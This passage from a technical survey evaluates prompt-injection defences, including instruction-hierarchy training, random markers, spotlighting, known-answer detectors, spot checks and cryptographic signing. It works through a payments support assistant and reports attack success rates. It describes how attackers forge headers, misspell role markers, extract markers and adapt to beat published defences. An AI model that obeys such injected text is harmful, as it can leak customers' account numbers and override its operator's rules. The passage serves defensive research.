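| Qwen3-32B | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20% |

Ordinary work seemed little affected. In 32 prompts without an attack, Qwen3-14B still made a tool call every time, and it chose the same function as before in 94% of them. With so few prompts, the true rate of lost tool calls could be as high as about 9%, and the researchers checked this on only one model.

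The reminder failed to redirect between 48% and 80% of the runs. Some of those runs may have dropped the attacker's action but also lost track of the user's task, so the share of successful attacks could be lower. However, Wang and colleagues added the reminder to recorded runs whose injections were already fixed, so the results are weak evidence of how it would work against an adaptive attacker, who could write an injection that gives the model a reason to disregard it.

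The same researchers also built a system that adds a reminder only when it detects danger. It tracks how far each new piece of text moves the model's hidden state in a direction associated with harmful runs, and adds the reminder once the total passes a threshold. They tested it on attacks that split a harmful task over several innocent-looking user messages. Across six models, it detected every attack and reduced their average success rate from 84% to 25%. The attacks that still succeeded, including about half of those on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, did so even though the model had received the reminder.

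This reminder quoted the suspicious passage, which made attacks succeed more often on some small models. In InjecAgent's data-stealing cases, the attack success rate rose from 33% to 87% on Qwen3-8B and from 7% to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B, though the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain because there were only 15 cases per model. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the quotation put the attacker's command at the end of the prompt, where a weak model treated it as the latest instruction. Larger models mostly treated it as an example of what to avoid. Per-turn rules that repeat the wording of an attack can therefore be risky with small models. Replacing the suspicious passage with a placeholder kept the success rate at 9% or lower on every model the researchers tried it on, though the agents usually completed fewer of their tasks.

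### Firmer wording

A company can also strengthen the rule itself. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), HiddenLayer's benchmark of conflicting instructions, measured the effect of this on 32 model configurations. When a user directly asked a model to break a plainly worded system rule, the models kept to the rule 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses, including one telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised this to 93.2%. When the rule also prescribed the exact refusal, the score dropped to 85.0%. However, a model then had to give that refusal as well as keep the rule to pass, so the drop does not mean that more models broke the rule.

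Firmer wording did less against instructions in tool results. Average compliance with the user's original instructions was 63.4% with no warning about tool results, 69.3% with a short warning and 76.2% with a detailed one. Results varied widely between models. The detailed warning raised Grok 4.20 from 31.0% to 88.9% but left Qwen3-235B at about 5%, so a warning that works on one model may not protect another.

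Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, combined an opening warning with a reminder after every tool result. Their agents worked in a command-line terminal, where injections appeared in files, configuration settings and program output. On a subset of attacks and tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, the combination cut average attack success across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. This was the largest reduction among the five defences in their main comparison, where two guard classifiers left success at about 44%. The effect of repetition alone is unknown because the result covers the opening warning and the reminders together.

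The side effects again varied by model. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's task completion rate under attack was 42.4 percentage points higher with the warnings than without them, while Gemma-3-12B's was 16.9 points lower.

### Training the ranking into the model

Warnings in the prompt instruct a model to rank its sources, whereas instruction-hierarchy training is meant to make it do so by default. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this training in 2024. Their ranking had no separate level for developers, but OpenAI added one later.

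Structured-query training is a related method with only two levels. In StruQ, an early version by Chen and colleagues, the application puts its instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt, divided by special tokens. Training teaches the model to follow the first part and treat the second purely as data. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a model without this training may ignore such separators.

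Treating all outside text as data can also be too strict. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another training method for agents, gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores every instruction in a tool result can't complete the task. The two-level scheme has no obvious way to allow such an instruction, while a ranking can allow it if it doesn't conflict with anything ranked higher.

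Guo and colleagues' *IH-Challenge*, a successor to the 2024 work, trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those that score well. Each task gave the model a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a certain word, and a short program checked whether the reply obeyed it. A second model wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested it on the current version, and revised it several times before it was used in training. The attacks therefore became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved.

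A model can do well on such tasks by refusing everything that mentions a password. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals as failures. When they left these requests out, resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The training produced large improvements on attacks the model had not seen:

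| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of resistance to conflicting instructions | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, attacks resisted | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, attacks resisted | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The last row is the most informative because the attackers could adapt. OpenAI recruited 127 people, paid bounties for successful attacks and let them revise their attempts. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 before training. Adding a second model to check the replies lowered their success rate to 7.1%. The perfect score on OpenAI's internal test is less reassuring because that test uses a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started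 low but climbed steadily.

Training also made reminders less useful. Repeating the higher-ranked rule after the lower-ranked message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of capability. On the trained model, the add-on defences that Guo and colleagues tried gave small gains with a larger loss of capability, and some made both robustness and capability worse. Training also lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in a comparison of chat answers, from 71% to 66%.

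### How far training has closed the gap

Independent tests suggest that training is working, at least for the best models. In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in a tool result, and GPT-5.4 resisted 97.2%. The average across all 32 configurations on these tool-result tests was 69.6%, compared with 84.6% when the conflict was between the user and the system prompt. Open models averaged 55.5% on tool results, so a company that chooses one for its support assistant may not get the protection reported for the leading commercial models.

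Some of the shortfall may come from a disagreement about the rules. McCauley and colleagues give tool results no authority to issue instructions, so a model fails if it follows a web page's instruction to add a disclaimer. Under Guo and colleagues' procedure, that instruction could be acceptable if nobody with higher authority had objected. Models did worst on requests to change the format or language of a reply, with 49.8% compliance. They obeyed limits on disclosure 80.3% of the time, but failing about one time in five is still far too often for a payments company.

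The benchmark's attacks also followed fixed templates within a single user turn. Some of the same models did worse on Nguyen and colleagues' longer tasks, where injections compromised GPT-5.4 in 12.6% of attacked runs and GPT-5 in 26.3%, according to a judge model.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% succeeded again.

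There is a more basic objection, which is that a ranking helps only if the model applies it to the right source. Let *m* be the chance that the model attributes the attacker's text to a more trusted sender. Let *h* be the chance that it follows the text when it makes that mistake, and *l* the chance that it follows the text when it does not. Then

*attack success rate* = *mh* + (1 − *m*)*l*

Hierarchy training mainly reduces *l*. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that a model can still give a lower-ranked request too much weight, so *l* is not yet zero. Even if it were, *mh* would remain, and training may increase *h*. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) makes this argument about the software that labels an agent's inputs. Training teaches models to give more influence to text under a privileged label, so it helps the attacker when the label is wrong. Four of six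 models followed Edelman and colleagues' forged user messages about as often as real ones, which suggests that *m* can be close to 1 for a well-made forgery.

Training can reduce *m* too, if it teaches models to recognise forgeries. After training, Guo and colleagues' model was much better at resisting attacks that insert a fake system message, although the training had not included that strategy. This result is encouraging but covers only one style of forgery on one model. Training cannot help when the application itself mislabels the text.

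Even when sources are labelled and ranked correctly, the ranking only resolves conflicts between their instructions. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a legitimate step in the user's task and carried them out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so the user might notice nothing wrong. A customer's letter could ask the assistant to send a copy of the reply to another address. If neither the company nor the staff member has restricted who may receive replies, that request conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction, so the ranking gives the model no reason to refuse.

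## Random markers, hidden test questions and spot checks

The payments company could make the support assistant's header harder to forge by putting a random marker on its genuine lines. The customer can't predict the marker, so a letter written yesterday cannot contain today's. The company could also ask a model a test question with a secret answer to see whether the letter disrupts the reply, or leave the prompt unchanged and have someone check a random sample of turns afterwards.

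### The chance of guessing a marker

A marker made of *k* random bits has 2<sup>*k*</sup> equally likely values. An attacker who makes *q* guesses succeeds with a probability of at most

*q* / 2<sup>*k*</sup>

A million guesses at a random 32-bit value (eight hexadecimal digits) have about a 0.023% chance of including the right one. At 96 bits, the chance is about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>. One message can contain many guesses, so the chance depends on the number of guesses rather than the number of messages.

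Some systems instead pick a separator at random from a fixed pool of *n*. An attacker who knows the pool has a 1/*n* chance of guessing the right one, or 1.2% with 84 separators. If the application picks a new separator for every request, an attacker who tries one each time has an even chance of guessing correctly at least once in 58 requests. A letter that lists ten separators has a 12% chance of including the right one.

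These figures assume that whatever checks the marker accepts only an exact match. A program does this reliably, but a language model may not.

### Spotlighting

Researchers at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, a family of methods that change outside text so the model can more easily tell where it came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a symbol. Encoding rewrites the whole document in a scheme such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads. In each case the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the document.

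The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate from around 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summarising and 8.0% for question answering, and encoding reduced it to zero and 1.8% respectively. However, encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much less accurate on ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text. The test was lenient, because an attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task entirely.

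Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, since anyone who learns the symbols can write them. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. A marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* has *N*<sup>*k*</sup> possible values, so five characters from a set of 32 give about 34 million. They also suggest inserting the marker at random places, because a marker that only replaces spaces would miss an attack written without them. They give no separate results for these random versions.

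Datamarking may work by garbling the attack rather than by showing the model where text came from. Google tried a version that inserted a control token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases. If so, keeping the marker secret matters less.

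### Separators that change with each request

In polymorphic prompt assembling, the application picks a pair of separators at random from a pool, puts the user's text between them, and names the pair in the system prompt. To build the pool in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 separators, kept the 20 that failed least often against strong attacks, and had a language model write variations on those. This left 84 separators, each of which failed against at most 10% of the attacks. Long separators with words such as "BEGIN" did best, and separators made of emoji all failed against at least 10%.

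Their formula for the attacker's chance of success has a second term for attacks that work even though the guess is wrong:

*P* = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · *p*

Here *p* is the average success rate after a wrong guess. With 84 separators and a *p* of 5%, correct guesses add 1.2 percentage points to the overall success rate and wrong guesses add 4.9. A pool of a million separators would remove almost all of the contribution from correct guesses but would not reduce the contribution from wrong ones.

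The main test used 1,200 attacks, each tried five times. Llama-3.3-70B did worst, with 8.17% of attempts succeeding, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 4.28%, GPT-4 at 1.92% and GPT-3.5 at 1.83%. The wording of the system prompt made a much larger difference than the size of the pool could. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues tried five ways of explaining the separators to GPT-3.5, using the same pool each time, and the attack success rate ranged from 21.24% to 94.55%. The main test also used the best wording, so the gap between 21.24% and 1.83% on the same model must come from other differences between the tests, such as the choice of attacks or separators.

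Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the pool with a new 96-bit marker for each request. These are their results for the strongest of 16 attacks, which disguises its words with digits and claims to be urgent:

| Model | Separator from the pool | New marker each time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% (difference not significant) |

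Unpredictability probably explains little of the improvement on Llama-3.3-70B. The attacks were fixed texts, and even an attacker who guessed from the pool would be right only about 1% of the time. The new markers also look different from the pooled ones, which seems a more likely cause, though the experiment did not test appearance and unpredictability separately. Guessing cannot explain the 38% that remained.

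Using a new marker for each request limits the damage from a leak, because a leaked marker is useless in the next request, whereas an attacker can reuse a leaked pooled separator when the application next draws it. One attack that inserted fake boundaries got the model to reveal a pooled separator in 46.7% of trials but never a one-time marker. A direct request to repeat the boundary worked every time with both. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest having software search each reply for anything shaped like a marker before sending it.

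### Secret tags on the answer

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), short for Formatting Authentication with Hash-based Tags, uses ordinary code for part of the checking. The application creates five secret tags for each query. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text in the prompt. The model has to write the other three around its reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answer to any other instructions it found. It doesn't have to refuse an injected instruction, as long as it puts the response inside the right tags. The code then keeps only the text inside the tags for the answer to the user.

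The application generates the tags with a message authentication code, but only as a source of unpredictable strings. It creates them before the answer exists, so a correct tag does not prove that the answer is what the user asked for. The researchers' example tags have eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits.

They tested three kinds of injected task: showing the user a link, answering an unrelated question and classifying some text. The table shows the range of attack success rates over these tasks, with 100 cases each:

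| Model | No defence | FATH, standard attack | FATH, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61–84% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60–98% | 0–4% | 26–34% |

The adaptive attacker knew how FATH worked but not the tags, and tried to get the injected answer into the section meant for the user. A guess at a 32-bit tag would be right about once in four billion attempts, so when the attack succeeded on Llama 3 8B, the model must have put the attacker's answer inside the genuine tags. In InjecAgent's simulated tool-use cases, the adaptive attack failed every time on both models.

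In another test on GPT-3.5, the adaptive attack succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the secret tags, and 34% to 56% of the time with the tags but without the instructions to sort answers into sections. FATH also lowered the quality of ordinary answers. Their scores out of 10, given by GPT-3.5, fell from 7.94 to 6.91 on GPT-3.5 and from 8.31 to 6.73 on Llama 3 8B. The researchers think this may be partly because the code removes the model's reasoning.

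### A random marker in the support assistant

Suppose the payments company draws a new 32-bit marker at every turn and puts it in front of its own line:

> 7c1e09ab. Turn 7. Source: application. Rule: do not disclose account numbers.

The application also tells the model to accept rules for this turn only if they carry that marker. The customer wrote the letter before the application drew the marker, so he or she could only have guessed it. Even if the letter contained a thousand guesses, the chance of a match would be about 0.00002%. A changing marker also makes it harder to pass off an old line as new, and preventing such reuse is the usual purpose of a nonce.

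The model may still accept a near copy, because it has only learned what such lines usually look like. The forged line in the letter could start with eight other digits but otherwise look right. A program would compare the two strings and reject the forgery. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a bare task instruction, attacks using misspelled role markers succeeded 93% of the time.

The customer might also get the model to repeat the marker, for example by asking in the letter for any reference codes to appear in the reply. If the staff member sends the draft without noticing, the customer learns the marker and can use it in a second letter, unless the marker changes every turn. An agent that browses the web would need a new marker for each call to the model, because a marker could leak in one web request and come back in the next page before the turn is over.

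Finally, the model may ignore the marker rule. Without forging a marker, the customer can openly ask for an exemption or claim that the marked rule has an exception.

Let *a*, *r* and *i* be the chances that an attack succeeds through a near copy, a repeated marker and an ignored rule. The overall chance of success is then at most

*q* / 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *a* + *r* + *i*

As an invented example, if *a* is 3%, *r* is 1% and *i* is 4%, the failure rate could be as high as 8%. Guessing adds almost nothing to that, so a 64-bit marker would be no safer in practice than a 32-bit one.

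### The cost to prompt caching

Random markers can also make a model more expensive to run. With prompt caching, the server stores its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. Each token's results depend on all the tokens before it, so when a marker changes, the server has to recalculate everything from the marker onwards.

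Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which the last 1,000 are new, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. If the random marker is among the new tokens, the prompt costs as much as 1,900 uncached tokens. If the marker is at token 101, only the first 100 tokens can come from the cache. The cost then rises to that of 9,910 uncached tokens, more than five times as much, and the reply takes longer to start.

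Both published designs put random values early in the prompt. Polymorphic prompt assembling names its separators in the system prompt, and FATH puts its tags there and in the worked examples that follow. A developer can avoid most of the cost by putting all the fixed text first and introducing each new marker with the latest message.

Earlier turns must then stay unchanged, including their markers. For the support assistant, the marked line from turn 6 would still be in the conversation when the application adds a marked line for turn 7. The model would have to accept only the latest marker, which is one more rule it might fail to follow.

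### Hidden test questions

Known-answer detection uses a secret to test whether a piece of text contains an injection. Before the assistant sees the customer's letter, the application sends it to a second model, the detector, with an instruction to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows. If the reply lacks the key, something in the letter has probably distracted the detector, and the application flags the letter. With *s* for the test instruction, *x* for the letter, *k* for the key and *g* for the detector, the rule is:

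flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*s*, *x*)

The method relies on the detector being easy to hijack. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found it the most effective of the detectors compared, although some attacks went undetected because they failed to override the test instruction.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detector to be even easier to hijack. Let *L* be a loss that is small when the detector returns the key. Training minimises

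−*L*(attacked text) + β*L*(clean text)

so the detector learns to lose the key when there is an injection and to return it when there isn't. The number β sets the balance between the two. During training, a simulated attacker keeps rewriting the attacked text so that the detector returns the key but the main model still carries out the attacker's task.

On nine existing attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the injections and wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts. The untrained version missed up to 21% and wrongly flagged up to 10%. Against three adaptive attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 6%, except when the real task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text, where it missed 87%. An attacker who only wants a different answer to the same question can use misleading content instead of a competing instruction.

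In the support assistant, the detector would probably also miss forged labels and fake case-file entries, since nothing in them would stop it from repeating the key.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found a more basic flaw in putting the key in the same prompt as the attacker's text. Their key was seven random letters, which is too many possibilities to guess (about 8 billion if all are capitals). But an injected instruction can tell the detector to return the key, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

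Let *e*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the detector follows the test instruction despite the injection, and *e*<sub>2</sub> the chance that it follows the injected instruction. The method treats the second outcome as a successful detection. If the injected instruction also produces the key, both outcomes count as misses:

*miss rate* = *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>

A detector that always follows one instruction or the other would then miss every attack. DataSentinel's training doesn't help here because it reduces *e*<sub>1</sub> by increasing *e*<sub>2</sub>. A longer key wouldn't help either.

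In these tests, DataSentinel's detector output the key 94% of the time on average. It caught between 1% and 13% of the attacks for six of the seven injected tasks, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which was also the task used to train it. The trained detector was about one percentage point better than the untrained model on older attacks, and up to 88 points worse on the new attack.

Liu and colleagues had already tried two handwritten attacks based on a similar idea and reported few misses. Different wording was evidently enough to reverse the result, which is a reason to be cautious about adaptive tests by a defence's own designers.

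### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a much broader set of adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defences with automated methods and human contestants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero.

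Their results cover several defences related to the ones described so far:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and looks for the same tool calls | Not stated | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

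Adaptive attacks also got past DataSentinel in every case, and the main model then did the attacker's task about as well as it would have with no defence. Attacks on StruQ, the structured-query method, succeeded in every case, mostly by imitating system messages. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters that classify incoming text, still let the attacker succeed 71% of the time.

Over 500 people took part in the human contest and produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

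Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and some of the automated attacks received the detector's scores as feedback. The rates therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how often they would fail against a customer who sends a single letter. The spotlighting they describe uses special delimiter tokens, so the result does not directly measure datamarking or random markers. But the same types of attack succeeded with and without the prompt-based defences, which suggests that the successful attacks did not depend on knowing the delimiter. If so, making it random would probably not have stopped them.

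### Spot checks

A spot check adds nothing to the prompt, so it doesn't affect caching and gives the attacker nothing to copy. After each turn, the company's software sends the turn to a reviewer with probability *p*. The reviewer can see from the application's stored list of messages that the forged line came from the customer's letter.

If an attacker succeeds in *m* forged turns and the company draws independently for each, the chance that it checks at least one of them is

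1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *p* at 5%, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one forged turn is 5% after one forged turn and 90% after 45. On average, 19 forged turns go unchecked before a reviewer sees one. Spot checks can therefore reveal an attack that someone keeps repeating, but they offer little protection to the first people whose account numbers leak.

The reviewer may also miss the forgery. If the reviewer recognises it with probability *d*, *pd* replaces *p* in the formula. If *d* is 60%, it takes 76 forged turns to reach a 90% chance of discovery. A language model would be a cheaper reviewer, but it would read the same letter, and the same forged line might mislead it.

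The draws have to be independent and unpredictable. If the company selects whole conversations instead of single turns, an attacker who puts 45 forged turns in one conversation has only a 5% chance of being checked. If it checks every twentieth turn, an attacker who can count the turns can avoid every check. The software should make the draw outside the model, after the reply is complete, so that nothing in the prompt reveals which turns the company will check.

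Random checks also let the company estimate how often its defences fail, which markers and hidden questions do not. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 turns a day, two of which leak an account number, and the company checks 100 turns a day at random. Reviewers will find a leak about every ten days, after roughly 20 have occurred. If reviewers who never miss a leak find none in 1,000 checked turns, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, or six leaks a day at this volume.

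## Signing instructions and checking the signature

Random markers fail mainly because a language model checks them, and it may accept a near copy. With cryptography, an ordinary program can do the check instead. A message authentication code is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Its normal purpose is to show that the message is unchanged and came from someone who holds the key, but FATH used one only as a source of unpredictable strings.

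### A tag for the application's line

Suppose the payments company sends its prompts through a gateway that it doesn't fully trust to a model server that it does. The application attaches a tag to its line at turn 7, and a program on the model server checks the tag before the model receives the prompt. The tag covers these fields:

| Field | Value at turn 7 | What the program compares it with |
|---|---|---|
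| Application | support-assistant | The application it expects |
| Session | 1827 | The conversation it is handling |
| Turn | 7 | The turn it is handling |
| Policy | Version 12, "do not disclose account numbers" | The policies now in force |
| Expiry | 14:05 | Its own clock |
| Nonce | A random 128-bit number | The nonces it has already accepted |

The application first has to turn the fields into a single string, and different headers must produce different strings. If it simply joined the values, session 182 at turn 71 and session 1827 at turn 1 would both become "18271", and a tag for one would be valid for the other. It can avoid this by writing each field's name and value in JSON, with the fields in alphabetical order and no optional spaces. This encoding is canonical, meaning each header can be written in only one way.

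The application then computes

*tag* = HMAC-SHA256(*K*, *encode*(*header*))

where *K* is the secret key and HMAC-SHA256 is a standard authentication code with a 256-bit result. Changing one character of the header produces an unrelated tag. Someone without the key has a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of guessing the right one.

The program on the model server checks the header as follows:

1. It encodes the header it received, computes the tag with its own copy of *K*, and compares the result with the tag it received.
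2. It compares the application, session, turn, policy and expiry with the values it expects.
3. It looks for the nonce among those it has already accepted, and stores it if it is new.
4. If any check fails, or if there is no header, it does not pass the prompt to the model.

An attacker could try several ways around this:

| Attempt | Does the tag match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway changes "do not disclose" to "disclose" | No | The program rejects the header |
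| The gateway resends the turn 7 header at turn 9 | Yes | The program rejects it because the turn is wrong and the nonce is old |
| The gateway copies the header into session 1904 | Yes | The program rejects it because the session is wrong |
| The gateway copies the header and edits the session number to fit | No | The program rejects the header |
| The gateway deletes the header | There is no tag | The program rejects the prompt, but only because it requires a header at every turn |
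| The customer's letter contains an untagged copy of the line | The program never checks it | The copy reaches the model |

In the second and third rows, the tag is genuine, so the header would pass the cryptographic check alone. Comparing the header with the current session and turn catches the attack.

The tag does not protect the rest of the prompt, so the gateway could leave the header alone and add a second system message that contradicts it. The application can prevent this by including a hash of the whole message list in the header, but then even harmless reformatting by the gateway makes the check fail.

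With an authentication code, anyone who can check a tag can also create one. If an outside provider runs the model server, the company may not want the provider to be able to write rules in the company's name. The company can instead use a digital signature, which it creates with a private key and the provider checks with the matching public key.

An expiry time does not replace the nonce. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, describe a similar scheme for requests to use a tool. Each signed request names the tool, the permitted scope, the policy and the time, and a program verifies it before the tool runs. They put the chance of a successful attack at no more than

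2<sup>−λ</sup> + ε/*T* + 2<sup>−κ</sup>

where λ and κ are the security levels of the signature and the hash, *T* is how long a request stays valid, and ε is the uncertainty in the clocks. Oddly, the middle term shrinks as *T* grows, although a longer validity period gives an attacker more time to resend a request. The term covers only requests accepted outside the permitted period. A copy sent within that period is still fresh, so a program needs a nonce or a counter to reject it.

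Jamshidi and colleagues report that their system rejected over 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed and policy-violating requests. Exact checks ought to reject all of them, so a company should test its verification code even when the cryptography is sound.

### An imitation with no tag

The last row of the table shows the attack from the start of this example. The program verifies the application's header and passes it to the model, along with a letter containing a line that looks much the same. Verification identifies the genuine line for the program, but the model still receives both lines as ordinary text.

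The model can't check the tag itself, because it can't distinguish a valid tag from 64 random digits by reading them. To check the tag, it would need the key, which an injected instruction could then make it reveal, and it would have to compute SHA-256 correctly without running a program.

A signature helps only if the result of the check changes what the model receives or what the system does. The software could refuse any prompt that contains an unverified header, or remove that header. It could also take the rule from the verified header and block any draft that contains an account number, however the model interpreted the letter.

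*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) proposes the first of these. The application wraps each part of the prompt in a "fence", a pair of tags that state the content's type, source, time and trust rating. It then digitally signs the content together with these labels. The company's instructions get a "trusted" fence and the letter an "untrusted" one. If the letter contains a forged "trusted" fence, a security gateway finds that the fence's signature is invalid and rejects the prompt before the model receives it.

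This stops exact imitations, but a customer could misspell the tags so that the gateway misses the fence but the model still recognises it, as often happened with misspelled role markers. A customer could also include a forged fence to stop the assistant from processing the case. The fence has a timestamp but no session or nonce field, so the gateway would need some other way to reject a genuine fence copied from another conversation.

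Peh tested fences on two leading providers' models with 300 attacks, such as a restaurant review containing a false end marker and a fake system note that demanded a particular rating. Without fences, 260 of the attacks (86.7%) succeeded, compared with none when fences were used. Creating and checking the fences took 0.224 seconds in total for 100 samples.

However, today's models are not trained to understand fences, so Peh explained them in the prompt. If an injected instruction is inside a correctly signed "untrusted" fence, the signature is valid and the gateway lets the prompt through. This part of the defence is therefore a prompt-level control, because it depends on the model obeying the label. No attack succeeded in 300 attempts, which is a good result, but it mostly measures how well two models followed an explanation when faced with fixed attacks. Defences with similar records did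 badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers.

### Codewords that the model recognises

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), an earlier proposal, relied entirely on a language model to check the signature. It replaced sensitive words in the user's instructions with a secret codeword. GPT-4 encoded the instructions, turning "delete this file" into "toeowx this file". For "toeowx", a second model had to output a command that deleted the file, and for plain "delete", an invalid command.

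The attackers' requests never led to a deletion. The second model also had to carry out genuine requests. A GPT-4 version carried out all of them, and a fine-tuned version of ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, carried out 73% to 100%, depending on the type of request.

The attackers in these tests used only plain commands without the codeword. Suo acknowledges that the protection depends on keeping the codeword secret. The codeword is a password rather than a signature, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the message. The same codeword that authorises deleting one file also authorises deleting another, and it can be reused later.

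The application also has to pass only the user's text through the encoder. If it passed the whole prompt, including an email with a hidden instruction to delete files, the encoder would put the codeword into the attacker's instruction too. Authentication codes have the same weakness if the application computes them for text it should not trust.

### Authenticated prompts

An agent often writes new instructions for itself or other agents as it works. If the staff member asks for a reply to the customer, the assistant may write further prompts to search the case file and look up the company's refund terms. A signature on the original request doesn't cover these prompts.

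Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing each one. An authenticated prompt contains

*P* = (*text*, *id*, *parent*, *policy*, σ)

where σ is a signature over the other fields, made with the agent's private key. Each derived prompt also carries the text and signature of its immediate parent and of the root prompt, which is the user's original request. Whoever receives it can trace it back to that request, and its size doesn't grow with the length of the chain.

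A policy has a set of allowed resources *A*, a set of denied resources *D*, and other limits such as read-only access. When the agent derives a prompt, software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

*A*<sub>child</sub> = *A*<sub>parent</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>tool</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>org</sub>

*D*<sub>child</sub> = *D*<sub>parent</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>tool</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>org</sub>

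The child may use a resource only if all three policies allow it, and any one of them can forbid it. For the other limits, the strictest applies. Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about chains of prompts built this way:

| Theorem | Meaning | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic restriction | A derived prompt never has more permissions than its parent | Intersecting sets cannot add members |
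| Transitive denial | A resource denied at one step stays denied at every later step | Uniting sets cannot remove members |
| Bounded derivation | No chain exceeds a fixed length | The software rejects longer ones |
| No privilege escalation | No later prompt can reach a resource that the root denies | This follows from transitive denial |

The theorems can each be proved in a few lines, and they hold whatever the model writes, as long as the software applies the rules every time. They also assume that someone has written the right policy, which is the hard part. Rajagopalan and Rao call this dependence on the policy the scheme's biggest limitation.

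They also overstate how well the signature stops injections. Suppose the customer's letter leads the assistant to try to look up the other party's account number. The assistant writes a new prompt asking for it, and that prompt is signed with the agent's own key. The signature is valid and the chain leads back to the staff member's request. Only a policy that denies access to account numbers could stop the lookup. Even that policy doesn't prevent the assistant from copying the number into the draft if it is in a case file that the assistant may read.

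The same work protects the agent's stored history with a hash chain. After each operation, the software computes

*H*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = SHA256(*H*<sub>*n*</sub> ‖ σ ‖ *result*)

where σ is the signature on the operation, *result* is what it returned, and ‖ means joining the values together. If someone later inserts a false record, the hashes no longer match. The chain also has a sequence number, and the software rejects any request whose number differs from the current one, which prevents replay within a session. A context identifier in each signature prevents transfer to another session. A hostile tool result that arrived through a permitted operation becomes a legitimate link in the chain, however, and the hashes will faithfully preserve it.

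### What the 100% detection rate covers

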